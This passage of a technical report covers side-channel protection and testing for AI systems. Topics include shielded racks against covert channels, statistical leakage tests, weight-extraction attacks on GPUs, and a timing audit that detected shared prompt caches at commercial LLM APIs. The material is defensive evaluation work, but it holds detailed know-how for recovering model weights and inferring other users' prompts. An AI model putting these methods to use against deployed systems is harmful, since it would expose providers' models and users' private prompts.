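MIRI's study covers covert channels created by a data centre's owner, rather than the theft of secrets by outsiders. In its scenario, inspectors monitor the data centre's network cables under an international agreement on AI, and the owner may try to send data secretly by another route, such as transmitters hidden in the servers. Because being caught even once would be ruinous for the owner, the defence can tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second and concentrate on making larger ones hard to hide.

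The design surrounds eight racks with sheet metal, and air, water and cables run through passages with at least two right-angle bends. Metal also separates the racks from each other, and the power cables have filters. Transmitters inside the enclosure fill the radio bands with noise. The inspectors know this noise in advance, so receivers can subtract it and detect other signals. Ordinary radios have reduced such noise by 39 dB. To limit a hidden signal in a 1 GHz band to one kilobit per second, the noise must be 62 dB stronger than the signal.

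Inspectors also open some of the equipment. If a fraction p of the racks contains a hidden device and an inspection never misses one, the chance of finding at least one in n random racks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten racks, this is 65% if a tenth of all racks contain a device, but only 10% if one in a hundred does.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the hardware. This assumes mass production for data centres worldwide, whereas manufacturers now build most of the filters by hand to order. The estimate leaves out guards, inspections and any computing time lost while inspectors open servers. Destructively inspecting ten racks, at $4 million each, would cost as much as protecting more than 2,000 racks at the higher figure.

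The study is based on a three-week survey of published work, and nobody has tested a prototype. It recommends that the parties to an agreement build one and try to defeat it before they trust the design. The low price is therefore a reason to build a prototype, but it is not yet reliable enough for budgeting.

An owner guarding a model against outsiders could use the same enclosures and filters, and would have less reason to suspect hidden transmitters, except in parts from a compromised supplier. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether shielded racks need to meet the full NSA 94-106 specification or a reduced version. A reduced version may be enough to protect against bulk copying of a large model's weights, but not if the same racks handle decryption keys or confidential prompts.

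## Laboratory tests for power and electromagnetic leakage

A laboratory can test a masked chip or a shielded rack by looking for any statistical sign that its signals depend on the secret, which is called leakage detection, or by trying to extract the secret, which is called attack-based evaluation. Detection takes less time and skill, but an attempted attack gives a better idea of the danger, so a careful evaluation includes both.

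### An evaluation, step by step

The evaluators first specify the secret to be protected, the attacker's position and the number of traces the attacker could collect. *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* (Goodwill, Jun et al., 2015) sets out the best-known procedure, test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), which was designed for encryption chips and first presented at a NIST workshop in 2011. The manufacturer must list the computations that an attacker could exploit, the countermeasures, and why it believes these are sufficient. The manufacturer also supplies a test unit that accepts chosen inputs but otherwise matches the product. If the product limits how often it uses one key, the evaluators take no more traces than an attacker could.

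To measure a small chip's power, evaluators put a resistor of up to 20 ohms in its supply line and record the voltage across it. A large GPU draws hundreds of amps at about one volt, so even a hundredth of an ohm would drop more than the whole supply voltage. Evaluators would have to use a magnetic probe instead and try many positions. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues found that every active block of cores on their Jetson board leaked weights, but some blocks leaked only some of the weights. Finding no leakage at one position therefore doesn't show that the whole chip is free of it.

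The recording equipment also limits what a test can find. For hardware, Goodwill and colleagues ask for a bandwidth of at least 80% of the chip's clock rate and a sampling rate of five times the bandwidth. At the Jetson's clock rate of 920 MHz, the minimum is about 3.7 billion samples per second, and Horvath and colleagues took 20 billion. For their radio experiment on a gaming card, they used a receiver that covered only 2 MHz around the clock frequency of 2,565 MHz. Such a receiver can show that a leak exists, but a clean result would apply only to that band.

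A trigger signal from the test unit starts each recording, or trace, at the same point in the computation. If the timing still varies, software shifts each trace until it best fits a reference. Horvath and colleagues also smoothed each trace over three to five clock cycles to cope with the variable timing of GPU threads. Poor alignment makes a leak look weaker than it is, and a later attacker may align the traces better, so TVLA requires the manufacturer to provide the best trigger it can.

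When recording traces, evaluators should alternate between the groups they want to compare. A chip's power draw drifts as it warms up, so recording one group in the morning and the other in the afternoon could produce a difference unrelated to the secret. Evaluators also check the chip's output after every run for malfunctions. They then test for leakage, try to exploit any leak they find, and report the results in enough detail for others to repeat the work.

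### Welch's t-test at every point

TVLA compares two groups of traces, A and B, at each moment in the computation. It uses Welch's t-test:

t = (X̄_A − X̄_B) / √( S_A²/N_A + S_B²/N_B )

where X̄ is a group's average measurement at that moment, S its standard deviation and N its number of traces. The bottom of the fraction is the typical difference that chance alone would produce. A value of t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as evidence of a leak.

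In the fixed-versus-random test, the chip processes the same input for every trace in group A and a random input for every trace in group B. For encryption, Goodwill and colleagues add as many as 896 narrower tests, each of which sorts the random traces by the value of a particular bit or byte inside the algorithm.

Suppose the averages at one moment are 10.00 and 10.02, and the standard deviation is 1 in both groups. With 100,000 traces per group,

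t = 0.02 / √(1/100,000 + 1/100,000) = 4.47

so the device just passes. With a million traces per group, the same leak gives t = 14.1 and the device clearly fails. A pass therefore holds only for the number of traces taken. Chance also moves t up or down by about 1 from one set of traces to the next, so a device with this leak would pass roughly half of all tests with 100,000 traces per group.

False alarms are a problem too, because a trace has so many points. If there is no leak, t still falls outside ±4.5 about 6.8 times in a million, so a million independent points yield about seven false alarms. Goodwill and colleagues therefore take two separate sets of traces and fail a device only if t crosses the threshold at the same moment and in the same direction in both. Without a leak, the chance of this anywhere in a million independent points is about one in 43,000. But the repeat also makes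 real leaks easier to miss. The device in the example would fail both halves only about a quarter of the time.

The method was tried on three devices running AES, a standard encryption algorithm. An unprotected smart card failed after four minutes of recording, and an unprotected FPGA failed after 50 minutes. A masked FPGA design passed with 216,000 traces and a highest t-statistic of 3.94. However, that device couldn't repeatedly encrypt the same data, so it didn't undergo the fixed-versus-random test, which covers the widest range of leaks. Jun and Rohatgi (2013) add that a failed test helps designers by showing which leaks remain.

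### Varying the inputs or the weights

When evaluators vary the input to a neural network and keep its weights fixed, the signal changes as the chip loads the input, multiplies it by the weights and passes the result to the next layer. A high t-value could come from any of these steps. If it comes from loading the input, the leak puts the user's prompt at risk but reveals nothing about the weights. An attacker who wants the weights usually knows the input already.

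In a fixed-versus-random weight test, the evaluators keep the input the same and load one fixed weight for group A and random weights for group B. A high t shows that the signal depends on the weight. They should repeat the test with several inputs, because an input of zero makes every product zero, whatever the weight is. They also need a test unit on which they can replace the weights, which is available to a service's owner but not to its customers.

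Horvath and colleagues ran both tests on the radio emissions from hardware running Llama 3.2 1B. In the input test, they changed the whole input and found large peaks in t throughout the recording with 50,000 traces. They filled all 32 places in the batch with the same input, which gives a clearer signal than a server handling 32 different users. In the weight test, they changed a single weight in the first layer and used 300,000 traces, and t again crossed the threshold. Because the timing varied, they combined t-tests from several alignments of the same traces. This can reveal a real leak, but it also makes a false positive more likely.

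### Leaks that leave the average unchanged

The t-test compares averages, and masking is designed to make the averages equal. In the earlier example of a bit split into two shares, the average power is the same whether the secret bit is 0 or 1, so the t-test finds no leak no matter how many traces the evaluators take.

A second-order test can find this leak. The evaluators subtract the average from each measurement, square the result and run the t-test on the squares. If the chip handles the two shares at different moments, they must combine measurements from both moments, as an attacker would. They usually don't know which moments to choose, so they must try every pair. A trace of 108,300 points has 5.9 billion pairs, which would produce about 40,000 false alarms at a threshold of 4.5 if the pairs were independent. The evaluators therefore need a higher threshold or a second set of traces.

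Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, propose comparing the whole distribution of the measurements instead. They use the Anderson–Darling test, which sorts the measurements from both groups into one list. With n measurements in each group, their formula simplifies to

A² = Σ dᵢ² / ( i(2n − i) )

where i runs from 1 to 2n − 1, and dᵢ is the number of group A measurements among the i smallest minus the number from group B. If the groups have the same distribution, they mix evenly and A² averages about 1. Mikulec and colleagues set the threshold at 11.18, which gives the same nominal false-alarm rate at each point as 4.5 does for the t-test.

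Suppose each group has 50 measurements, and all of group B's lie between the lowest 25 and the highest 25 of group A's. The two averages can be equal, in which case t is 0, but A² is 12.5, which exceeds the threshold.

The researchers tested a microcontroller that computed one neuron of a digit-recognition network. The neuron multiplies 784 inputs by their weights, and the program shuffled the order of the multiplications on every run. The researchers changed only the first input. Two tests compared a fixed value with random values, and two others compared two fixed values. Each group had 25,000 traces, and the researchers examined 108,300 points in each trace.

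A² stayed above its threshold in all four tests from about 20,000 traces per group onward, while t was generally still close to 4.5 at 25,000. This suggests that A² needs at least a fifth fewer traces than the t-test, but the experiment ended too soon to measure how many the t-test needs. In one fixed-versus-random test, t never reached 4.5, while A² exceeded 11.18 at three points. Those three crossings are weak evidence by themselves, because chance would produce an average of 0.7 if all the points tested were independent, and the researchers didn't require a second set of traces to confirm each one.

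They provided better evidence by attacking the first weight with CPA, the correlation attack described earlier. They combined the measurements at the two moments with the most prominent peaks in A². With 50,000 traces, the correct exponent ranked first among the candidates, which didn't happen when they chose the moments by t. The exponent of a floating-point number gives its rough size, in this case between 0.0625 and 0.125. The attack didn't recover the sign or the remaining digits. It also assumed that the weight was between −0.5 and 0.5, in steps of 0.0001, which leaves only 14 possible exponents. The result shows that the Anderson–Darling test can find a useful leak that the t-test misses, but the attack is still far from recovering a model protected by shuffling.

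An older alternative, the chi-squared test, can also detect differences in the shape of a distribution. It requires evaluators to sort the measurements into bins, and Mikulec and colleagues found that the best number of bins ranged from 10 to 50 depending on the test. The Anderson–Darling test doesn't require bins. Running it alongside the t-test makes sense because both can use the same traces.

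### How many traces a test needs

Evaluators can decide in advance how small a leak they want to find. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, recommend a standard calculation for this. If d is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, a t-test with a threshold of 4.5 will detect it 95% of the time with about

n = 2 × (4.5 + 1.645)² / d² ≈ 75.5 / d²

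traces per group. The 1.645 sets the 95% detection rate. The table also shows how well an observer could tell the groups apart from one point in a single trace, if the noise follows a bell curve.

| Difference d | Traces per group | Correct guesses from one point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,900 | 54% |
| 0.04 | 47,000 | 50.8% |
| 0.02 | 189,000 | 50.4% |
| 0.001 | 75.5 million | 50.02% |

Whitnall and Oswald attacked AES on three unprotected or lightly protected devices and found that the smallest difference they could exploit was about 0.04. They suggest that evaluators also consider differences of 0.001, because other researchers have broken masked hardware with up to 500 million traces. Evaluators can report the smallest difference their test would probably have detected, which is more useful than reporting only "no leak found". With two million traces per group, for example, they can state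 that they would probably have found any difference above 0.006 at the points and probe positions they tested.

### Why a lower t is not proof of security

The number of traces needed for a simple attack grows with 1/d², and t is proportional to d. If a defence cuts t to a third, an attacker who uses the same moment and method therefore needs about nine times as many traces. The edge-TPU defence described earlier reduced the peak t in one layer from 312 to 101, so such an attack would need about 9.5 times as many.

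The t-test examines each moment separately, but an attacker can combine many. If the two groups differ by 0.02 standard deviations at each of 10,000 independent moments, an attacker who combines them can guess a single trace's group correctly 84% of the time, compared with 50.4% from any one moment. Random delays and shuffling can also reduce t merely by spreading a leak over more moments.

A high t-statistic doesn't prove that an attacker can recover the secret. On the unprotected FPGA tested by Goodwill and colleagues, t reached 190 in the fixed-versus-random test but never exceeded 5.54 in the tests on particular values inside the algorithm. Most of what the first test detected was evidently not a simple leak of those values.

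Attack-based evaluation measures the danger more directly. Evaluators rank all candidates for a secret and record how many traces they need before the correct one ranks first. They should repeat the ranking with the traces in different orders, as Mikulec and colleagues did ten times, because a single run may succeed early by chance.

In the *Kraken* radio experiment, 300,000 traces were enough to detect the effect of one weight, but two million traces recorded through glass weren't enough to recover a weight reliably. Results were better with one million traces recorded from 25 cm away without the glass. Detection can therefore warn of a leak before anyone can exploit it.

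Attack-based evaluation is limited by the evaluators' skill. *Kraken* needed far fewer traces than BarraCUDA, largely because it used a better leakage model, and MACPruning mostly withstood ordinary CPA but not an attack designed for it. The number of traces in an evaluation report is thus only an upper limit on what a better attacker would need. An owner should keep the number of traces an attacker could collect well below that limit.

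### What the standards require

ISO/IEC 17825 is an international standard for testing encryption modules, such as the chips that store keys. It applies to the two highest of four security levels, 3 and 4, which are unrelated to RAND's SL3 and SL4. Evaluators test the module through the inputs and outputs available at its outer boundary (ISO, 2024). ISO describes the approach as "push-button", with repeatable tests at moderate cost.

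Whitnall and Oswald criticised the 2016 edition, which relied on TVLA but set a much looser threshold, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm at every point. Even with the rule that both sets of traces must agree, a module with no leak would fail more often than not once its traces had 600 points. The edition also set trace counts of 10,000 for level 3, too few to detect a difference of 0.04 reliably, and 100,000 for level 4. It compared only averages, so it could miss leaks from masked chips. ISO replaced it in 2024.

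FIPS 140-3 is the main standard for encryption modules in the United States and Canada. Saarinen explains that it requires evidence that side-channel countermeasures work, and that tests at security levels 3 and 4 are expected to use the methods in ISO/IEC 17825. A certificate covers the module and its keys. If the module stores the key to a model's encrypted weights, the certificate does not cover the GPU that computes with the decrypted weights.

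Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, tests products by attacking them instead. Its evaluators look for vulnerabilities and rate each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. Whitnall and Oswald write that evaluators of smart cards and similar chips try all the most effective known attacks, as selected by an expert group called JHAS. The group doesn't publish its list, and Whitnall and Oswald argue that the number of attacks is growing too fast for this approach to last. However, the approach does estimate how much effort a theft would take, which is what matters most to a model's owner.

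TEMPEST tests compare the strength of emissions with a fixed limit. Under NSA's *NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92* (1999), a partly declassified US standard, testers run the equipment in a place with very little radio noise, normally a shielded chamber. The devices that feed it data stay outside, so testers don't mistake their signals for a leak. With the equipment switched off, anything the antenna picks up must be below the limit. The testers then switch it on, search for the position with the strongest radiation and measure from one metre away. They look for signals that correlate with the unencrypted data and record them even if they are below the limit. They also test the cables. The sponsoring organisation must approve the chamber and the instruments, normally every three years.

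The limits are still secret. Kuhn objects that civilian buyers can't tell how much protection a certified product offers or whether it is worth the price. An owner can derive a limit from Kuhn's estimates. With the figures given earlier, an eavesdropper 100 metres away gets a signal-to-noise ratio only 2 dB worse than a single measurement at 1 metre. To keep the eavesdropper's ratio at or below −20 dB, the signal at 1 metre must be at least 18 dB below the noise. To check a signal that weak, the owner's testers would need to average about 630 recordings, which would bring it to 10 dB above the noise.

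### What changes when the secret is a model

A model has too many weights to test individually, so evaluators must test a sample. If they test 300 weights chosen at random and none leaks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the weights leak enough for the test to detect. In a model with 70 billion weights, 1% is still 700 million. Sampling from every kind of layer and every block of cores would make the result more convincing than testing 300 weights in the first layer.

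The traces are also much longer. A decoding step of 5 milliseconds, sampled 10 billion times per second, has 50 million points. Storing 200,000 such traces at one byte per point takes 10 terabytes. A single t-test on these traces with a threshold of 4.5 would produce about 340 false alarms if the points were independent, so the second set of traces is essential.

An encryption module can replace its key before an attacker has collected enough traces to recover it, but a developer can't replace a model's weights without changing the model. A server that runs 50 decoding steps per second uses every weight in a dense model (one without separate experts) 4.3 million times a day. A test with 100,000 traces per group therefore covers little more than an hour of normal operation. To protect weights that stay in service for months, evaluators have to test with far more traces or assume that a real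 attacker could be much stronger than the one the test simulates.

A user normally sends a prompt only once, so an attacker gets one trace of the prefill and can't average the noise away. A test that repeats the same prompt 100,000 times can therefore fail a system over a difference too small for an attacker to detect in one trace. A better test is to train a classifier on recordings from an identical machine and measure how much it can infer from one new trace, including whether the model refused to answer.

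Evaluators also need to define success differently for model weights than for encryption keys. An attacker with part of a key may still have too many combinations to try, but a model may work reasonably well with approximate weights. Recovering only the sign and exponent of each weight would fail a test for exact recovery but might still save a thief much of the cost of training. Evaluators should therefore load the recovered information into a copy of the model, train it further on public data, and compare its performance with that of a copy trained for the same time without the stolen information.

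## Testing software, serving systems and live deployments

Power and radio measurements show what information a chip leaks, but many leaks in AI systems come from software. Developers can check the code for these before release. Once a service is running, anyone with two accounts can test it from outside.

### Timing tests, trace comparison and proof

The simplest way to test code is to run it many times with different secrets and compare how long it takes. *Dude, is my code constant time?* (Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede, 2016) introduced a small tool for this called dudect. Its usual test is TVLA's fixed-versus-random comparison, applied to a function's running times instead of power or radio measurements.

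In an example from Reparaz and colleagues, dudect tests a password check built on memcmp, a standard routine that can stop at the first character that doesn't match. After 370,000 measurements the t-statistic was 1,271, an obvious leak. Smaller leaks need more runs. If a secret adds one clock cycle to a function whose running time has a standard deviation of 100 cycles, the difference is 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting it takes about 755,000 runs per class, by the t-test formula given earlier. If each run takes a microsecond, the runs for both classes take under two seconds in total.

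dudect sees only the total time. CRoCS, a research group at Masaryk University, points out that it misses code that takes different paths of equal length. An embedding lookup can behave in a similar way, taking the same time for every token but touching different pages of memory.

Trace comparison finds such lookups. Microwalk and DATA, two tools from 2018, run a program with different secrets and record the instructions it executes and the memory addresses it uses. An instruction that uses different addresses for different secrets may leak them, and the tool can show the developer where it is. Some programs use different addresses on every run even when the secret stays the same, as oblivious RAM does by design. DATA therefore also runs the program repeatedly with a fixed secret and tests whether the addresses vary differently when the secret changes. Microwalk can estimate the size of a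 leak in bits, but a test with 16 secrets can measure at most log₂16 = 4 bits.

Both methods can miss a leak that their test inputs don't trigger. Suppose a tokeniser takes an unusual branch for one prompt in 10,000. A test with 1,000 random prompts has about a 10% chance of including such a prompt.

A formal proof covers every input. ct-verif considers two copies of a program with the same public inputs and different secrets, and tries to prove that both always take the same branches and use the same memory addresses. It works on the compiler's intermediate code, so the last stage of compilation can still add a branch. Ledger Donjon (2024), the security team of a company that makes hardware wallets, argues for checking the finished machine code instead and recommends the tool Binsec. Developers have to write a small driver program for each function they check, which Ledger Donjon describes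 as one of the main difficulties.

Binsec's guarantee assumes that each instruction takes the same time whatever numbers it works on. Intel's AMX unit breaks that assumption, because it multiplies zeros faster when it is cold. A timing test on the real processor could catch this difference, which a proof that relies on the assumption would miss.

| Leak | Timing test | Trace comparison | Proof on machine code |
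|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup at an address that depends on the secret | Found only if the times differ | Found | Found |
| Rare branch that few inputs trigger | Usually missed | Usually missed | Found |
| Branch added by the compiler | Found only if the times differ | Found if an input triggers it | Found |
| Multiplication that is faster for zeros | Found on affected hardware | Missed | Missed |

Microwalk, DATA and ct-verif were built for code that runs on CPUs. Traces of the host program show which GPU operations it starts, but not the addresses that the GPU uses. dudect needs no model of the hardware, so it can time a function that starts GPU work and waits for it to finish. It would still miss secret-dependent addresses inside the GPU if they didn't change the total time.

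None of these tools can prove that a whole inference stack is constant-time, and most stacks aren't meant to be, since they finish sooner when the answer is short. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues) analyses the side channels of applications, rather than single functions, inside confidential virtual machines. For an inference service, it makes sense to reserve proofs for small pieces such as the sampling loop, compare traces for the tokeniser and the rest of the host's code, and time the complete service.

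### Testing a service from outside

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of complete services, which checks whether commercial providers share cached prompts between customers. The test compares the time to first token (TTFT) for prompts that should hit the cache with the TTFT for prompts that can't.

Each prompt consists of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, making it 5,000 tokens long. The chance that two such prompts share their first 15 tokens is below 10⁻²⁵, so a new prompt will almost certainly miss the cache. To produce a hit, one account acts as the victim and sends a prompt between 1 and 25 times. Another account then sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens and a different ending. The testers limit every answer to one token, so the total response time equals the TTFT. They collect 250 response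 times each for hits and misses, in random order, so that heavy server load affects both similarly.

Testers need a new prompt for each measurement because sending a prompt puts it in the cache. If they reused one, they might only detect their own earlier request.

Response times include occasional very slow answers, which distort an average. Gu and colleagues therefore use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distributions:

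D = max over t of [ F_hit(t) − F_miss(t) ]

F(t) is the share of answers that have started by time t. If 70% of the supposed hits but only 30% of the misses have started after 300 milliseconds, D is at least 0.4. With n measurements of each kind, the probability of a gap this large by chance is roughly

p ≈ e^(−nD²)

which for n = 250 and D = 0.4 is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. The audit covered 22 models, and at the usual 5% threshold about one of them would have failed by chance even if no provider cached anything. Gu and colleagues set the threshold at 10⁻⁸ and divided it by the number of variants they might try on the same service, up to six. A model then fails only if the gap D reaches about 0.28.

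### What the audit found

The team tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024 and detected caching at eight of them. Seven of the eight shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model.

| Provider and model | Widest sharing found | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | All customers | 1.00 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.90 |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.84 |
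| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 0.80 |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 0.78 |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.77 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.71 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | One organisation | 0.84 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | One organisation | 0.79 |

Average precision measures how well response time separates supposed hits from misses. Guessing would score 0.5. Replicate scored 1 because every supposed hit was faster than every miss. The Replicate score uses times reported by the server, while the others use times measured by the customer. More than half of the services reported their processing time, often in undocumented response fields. Customers rarely need those fields, and removing them would make an attacker's measurements noisier.

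Anthropic and OpenAI had documented that they share caches within an organisation for the two models at the bottom of the table. The measurements match this documentation, which is good evidence that the method works.

A shorter test would have missed the shared cache in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns text into lists of numbers for search. Gu and colleagues found no significant difference across organisations when the victim sent one or five requests, but with 25 requests, p fell to 10⁻¹⁹. They suspect that OpenAI spread requests over several servers with separate caches. With ten servers, a single victim request would cache the prompt on only one of them, so D would be about 0.1 and p about 0.08. After 25 requests, 93% of the servers would have the prompt cached. Repeating the request makes it easier to detect that customers share a cache, but it overstates the danger to someone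 who sends a prompt once.

DeepSeek reports in its responses how many tokens came from the cache. These counts confirmed that the test was producing cache hits, and that DeepSeek keeps each user's cache separate, as it says it does. The response times still showed no significant difference between hits and misses. Finding no timing difference therefore doesn't mean that a service has no cache, and a measurable gap could appear later if the provider adds customers or changes hardware.

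A test can also come back negative because the prompts were too short or the traffic was too heavy. On the services that Gu and colleagues examined further, accuracy was fairly stable above about 1,000 tokens and fell to chance as prompts became very short. Heavy traffic can hide the difference altogether, so an operator should test at one request per second as well as at full load. The tests should use long prompts and cover every type of GPU in use. Outsiders can't set the load, but they can repeat the test at quiet hours.

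Gu and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy and model size at Fireworks, but Pennas and colleagues measured larger gaps for larger models. Commercial providers may run their larger models on more GPUs, which would shrink the gap.

The audit also indicated that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small is a decoder-only model, a detail OpenAI hadn't published. It produced cache hits for prompts that shared only an opening, which is possible only if each token ignores the tokens after it, as in decoder-only models. The embeddings returned after a hit also differed slightly from the usual ones, by between 0.00001 and 0.0001 in each coordinate. Delaying the response to hide a hit's timing would not remove this difference.

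Gu and colleagues could not extract another user's prompt token by token, because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token over the internet. They think earlier extraction attacks that worked in the laboratory are unlikely to be a real threat at present, partly because those attackers had no network delays and could clear the cache between guesses. They accept that prompts built from a known template with a few private fields would be easier targets.

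The researchers told the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service. The paper doesn't say what each of the others did, and the measurements are two years old, so a customer who depends on separate caches today should run the test again. One test of a chat model cost between $1.69 and $8.44, even with 25 victim requests per sample.

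### Reviews by outside specialists

Customers can't see a provider's internal servers, so some providers pay specialists to examine them. Google hired the security company NCC Group to review Private AI Compute, which uses Google's AI chips to process requests from phones and is meant to keep those requests private even from Google's administrators. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

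Testers found a timing leak in Google's system, which tries to prevent anyone from linking a request to its sender. One server checks that the phone is genuine and issues a token, disguised so that Google can't recognise it later. The phone then sends its request through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's IP address. But the server that issues tokens can identify the user, so an insider who compares its recorded times with those of the server that runs the model can guess which user sent which request.

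Timing makes it easier to link a request to a user when traffic is low. If 2,000 phones obtain tokens each second and a request normally follows within a tenth of a second, about 200 users could have sent a given request. If only one phone obtains a token every ten seconds, there is usually only one candidate. Each of the connection's four steps narrows the range of possible times. People with unusual habits, such as uploading very long documents, are also easier to pick out.

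NCC Group rated the overall risk as medium and the ease of exploitation as low. It still called timing attacks the most prominent risk to users' privacy, because a single insider might carry them out, probably without being noticed. Google replied that the risk is theoretical and that the number of users adds enough noise. NCC Group understood that Google was developing a mitigation, but the report lists the problem only as "Reported" and doesn't confirm a fix.

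The consultants also noted that Google doesn't pad messages before encrypting them, which exposes their lengths. The timing of requests can also leak information, since a phone may send a request for a summary whenever an email arrives. They advised padding for especially sensitive uses but didn't list either leak as a formal finding.

Google says an external auditor "validated that our system design meets strict privacy and security guidelines". The auditor, NCC Group, concluded more narrowly that Google had robustly limited the exposure of users' data unless Google as a whole organisation decided otherwise. The review left out the AMD SEV-SNP platform that protects several of the servers, and its scope doesn't mention power or radio measurements. Much of the work was reading designs, code and settings, and the consultants recommended that Google also test the running system. The report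 is useful evidence about the relay, but it provides little evidence about the channels that an operator with a probe or an interposer could use.

NCC Group's *Reports* page also lists a 2025 review of the service that summarises WhatsApp messages for Meta.

### Audits of data-centre hardware

A service also depends on firmware in its processors, GPUs and network cards, which most buyers can't inspect. In 2023, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre designs, launched a shared audit scheme with Microsoft and Google called the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.). Microsoft says earlier audits usually benefited only the cloud provider that requested them. Under S.A.F.E., the manufacturer hires an approved reviewer and can publish a signed summary for all its customers.

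The OCP Security Workgroup's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) defines three scopes. Scope 1 covers the firmware's code and architecture, and Scope 2 adds the boundaries between components, including trusted execution environments. Side channels appear only in Scope 3, which covers physical attacks and requires cryptographic circuits to resist side-channel analysis. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026), the parts that may need Scope 3 include security processors, circuits that hold long-term secrets, and the root of trust (the component that checks all the others). Reviewers should ideally examine the circuit design, measure side channels and try to induce faults.

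The framework gives the example of a processor that has a Scope 3 review for its root of trust but only a Scope 2 review for its ordinary cores. If a GPU were reviewed in the same way, its manufacturer could publish a clean Scope 3 report even if the units that multiply the weights leaked as they did in *Kraken*.

S.A.F.E. has no pass mark. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, explain that the programme only assures customers that a review followed the common procedure. The manufacturer decides whether to publish the report, so a missing one could mean that nobody reviewed the device or that the results were unfavourable. Microsoft has required audits for some boot firmware since October 2025, according to IOActive's *Open Compute Project Security Appraisal Framework Evaluation*, but the requirement covers only Scope 1, which doesn't include side-channel analysis.

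The Open Compute Project added a list of requirements called S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), written by Hummel (2026). Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* reports that accelerators such as GPUs need a root of trust protected against side-channel and fault attacks, and that a Scope 3 review checks whether the hardware provides that protection. The article ends by promoting a testing service, but its account is consistent with the framework's emphasis on keys. S.O.L.I.D. also requires hardware encryption of system memory, but the encryption in Intel and AMD servers didn't stop the interposer attacks described earlier.

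Both schemes therefore cover side channels that threaten the device's keys. A buyer who wants protection for weights or prompts has to negotiate a broader review with the manufacturer. The framework allows this because the two sides agree on the scope in advance.

### Testing again after changes

S.A.F.E. requires a review of every production version of a device's firmware. Reviewers can focus on what changed, and IOActive expects this to cut the work of reading code by 75% to 90%. The same practice suits AI services because they change more often than firmware, and an update that makes a model faster can easily bring back a leak.

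| Change | What could go wrong | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or library | A masked selection becomes a branch | Check of the machine code; timing test |
| Driver or firmware | Tenants gain access to shared counters or timers | Measurements from a neighbouring tenant |
| Batching or scheduling | The order or pace of answers reveals other users' text | TTFT and token timing, at low and high load |
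| Cache settings | Customers share entries again | Audit with accounts in different organisations |
| Model | Refusals become shorter; routing among experts changes | Classifier trained on packet sizes and timing |

Many of these tests can run automatically before each release. Ledger Donjon built cargo-checkct to make machine-code checks easier to automate this way. For statistical tests, the significance threshold has to allow for the number of tests run. Fifty tests a night at the 5% level would raise two or three false alarms a night, and developers would soon ignore them. At a threshold of one in 100,000, the same tests would raise one about every five and a half years. Detecting real leaks then takes more measurements, which is practical for a program that can run a million times in a few seconds.

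An old version with a known leak is also worth keeping so that the tests can be run on it regularly. If they no longer find the leak, something is wrong with the tests. DeepSeek's token counts served a similar purpose in the caching audit by confirming that the prompts were hitting the cache even though the response times looked the same.

Automatic tests repeat the attacks their developers thought of. An independent laboratory is more likely to try other attacks and has less reason to excuse a bad result. S.A.F.E. bars reviewers that are controlled by the audited company or affiliated with sellers of software exploits. Kondziela and colleagues add that a reviewer can refuse to issue the summary if the manufacturer withholds too much information. The owner of an AI service could put similar terms in its contract with the laboratory, along with the laboratory's right to publish the scope of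 its review.

The published scope should name the channels that nobody tested as well as those that passed. For an inference service, a useful entry would state the observer's position, the software version, the number of measurements and the smallest leak the test could have detected. A customer who reads "GPU power draw: not tested" knows to rely on the guards at the building until someone measures that channel.

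## Deciding which systems justify the cost

A protective measure is worth buying when

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the amount by which the measure lowers the probability of a loss, L is the size of the loss, and C is the measure's cost over the same period. The cost includes slower answers, extra hardware and lost working time. Δp is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on what else a thief could do.

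### One path among several

Suppose that in any year a thief has a 1% chance of copying a model through a side channel and, independently, a 10% chance of getting it from an insider. The chance that at least one route works is

1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.109

or 10.9%. Removing the side channel altogether lowers this only to 10%. Halving the insider risk lowers it to about 6%, so an owner who can afford only one of the two should usually deal with insiders first.

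Side-channel protection can be worth its cost even while the insider risk remains. In this example, it lowers the total risk by 0.9 percentage points. If the owner had already cut the insider risk to 1%, it would lower the total by 0.99 points, so its value barely changes. For a loss of $10 billion, a 0.9-point reduction saves an expected $90 million a year.

The result is different if a single determined attacker chooses between the two routes. That attacker will try the insider route because its risk to the owner is higher (10% versus 1%), so removing the side channel achieves nothing. Once the owner has cut the insider risk to 0.5%, the attacker will switch to the side channel, and removing it halves the overall risk from 1% to 0.5%. Against this attacker, side-channel protection helps only owners who have already reduced the risk from easier routes.

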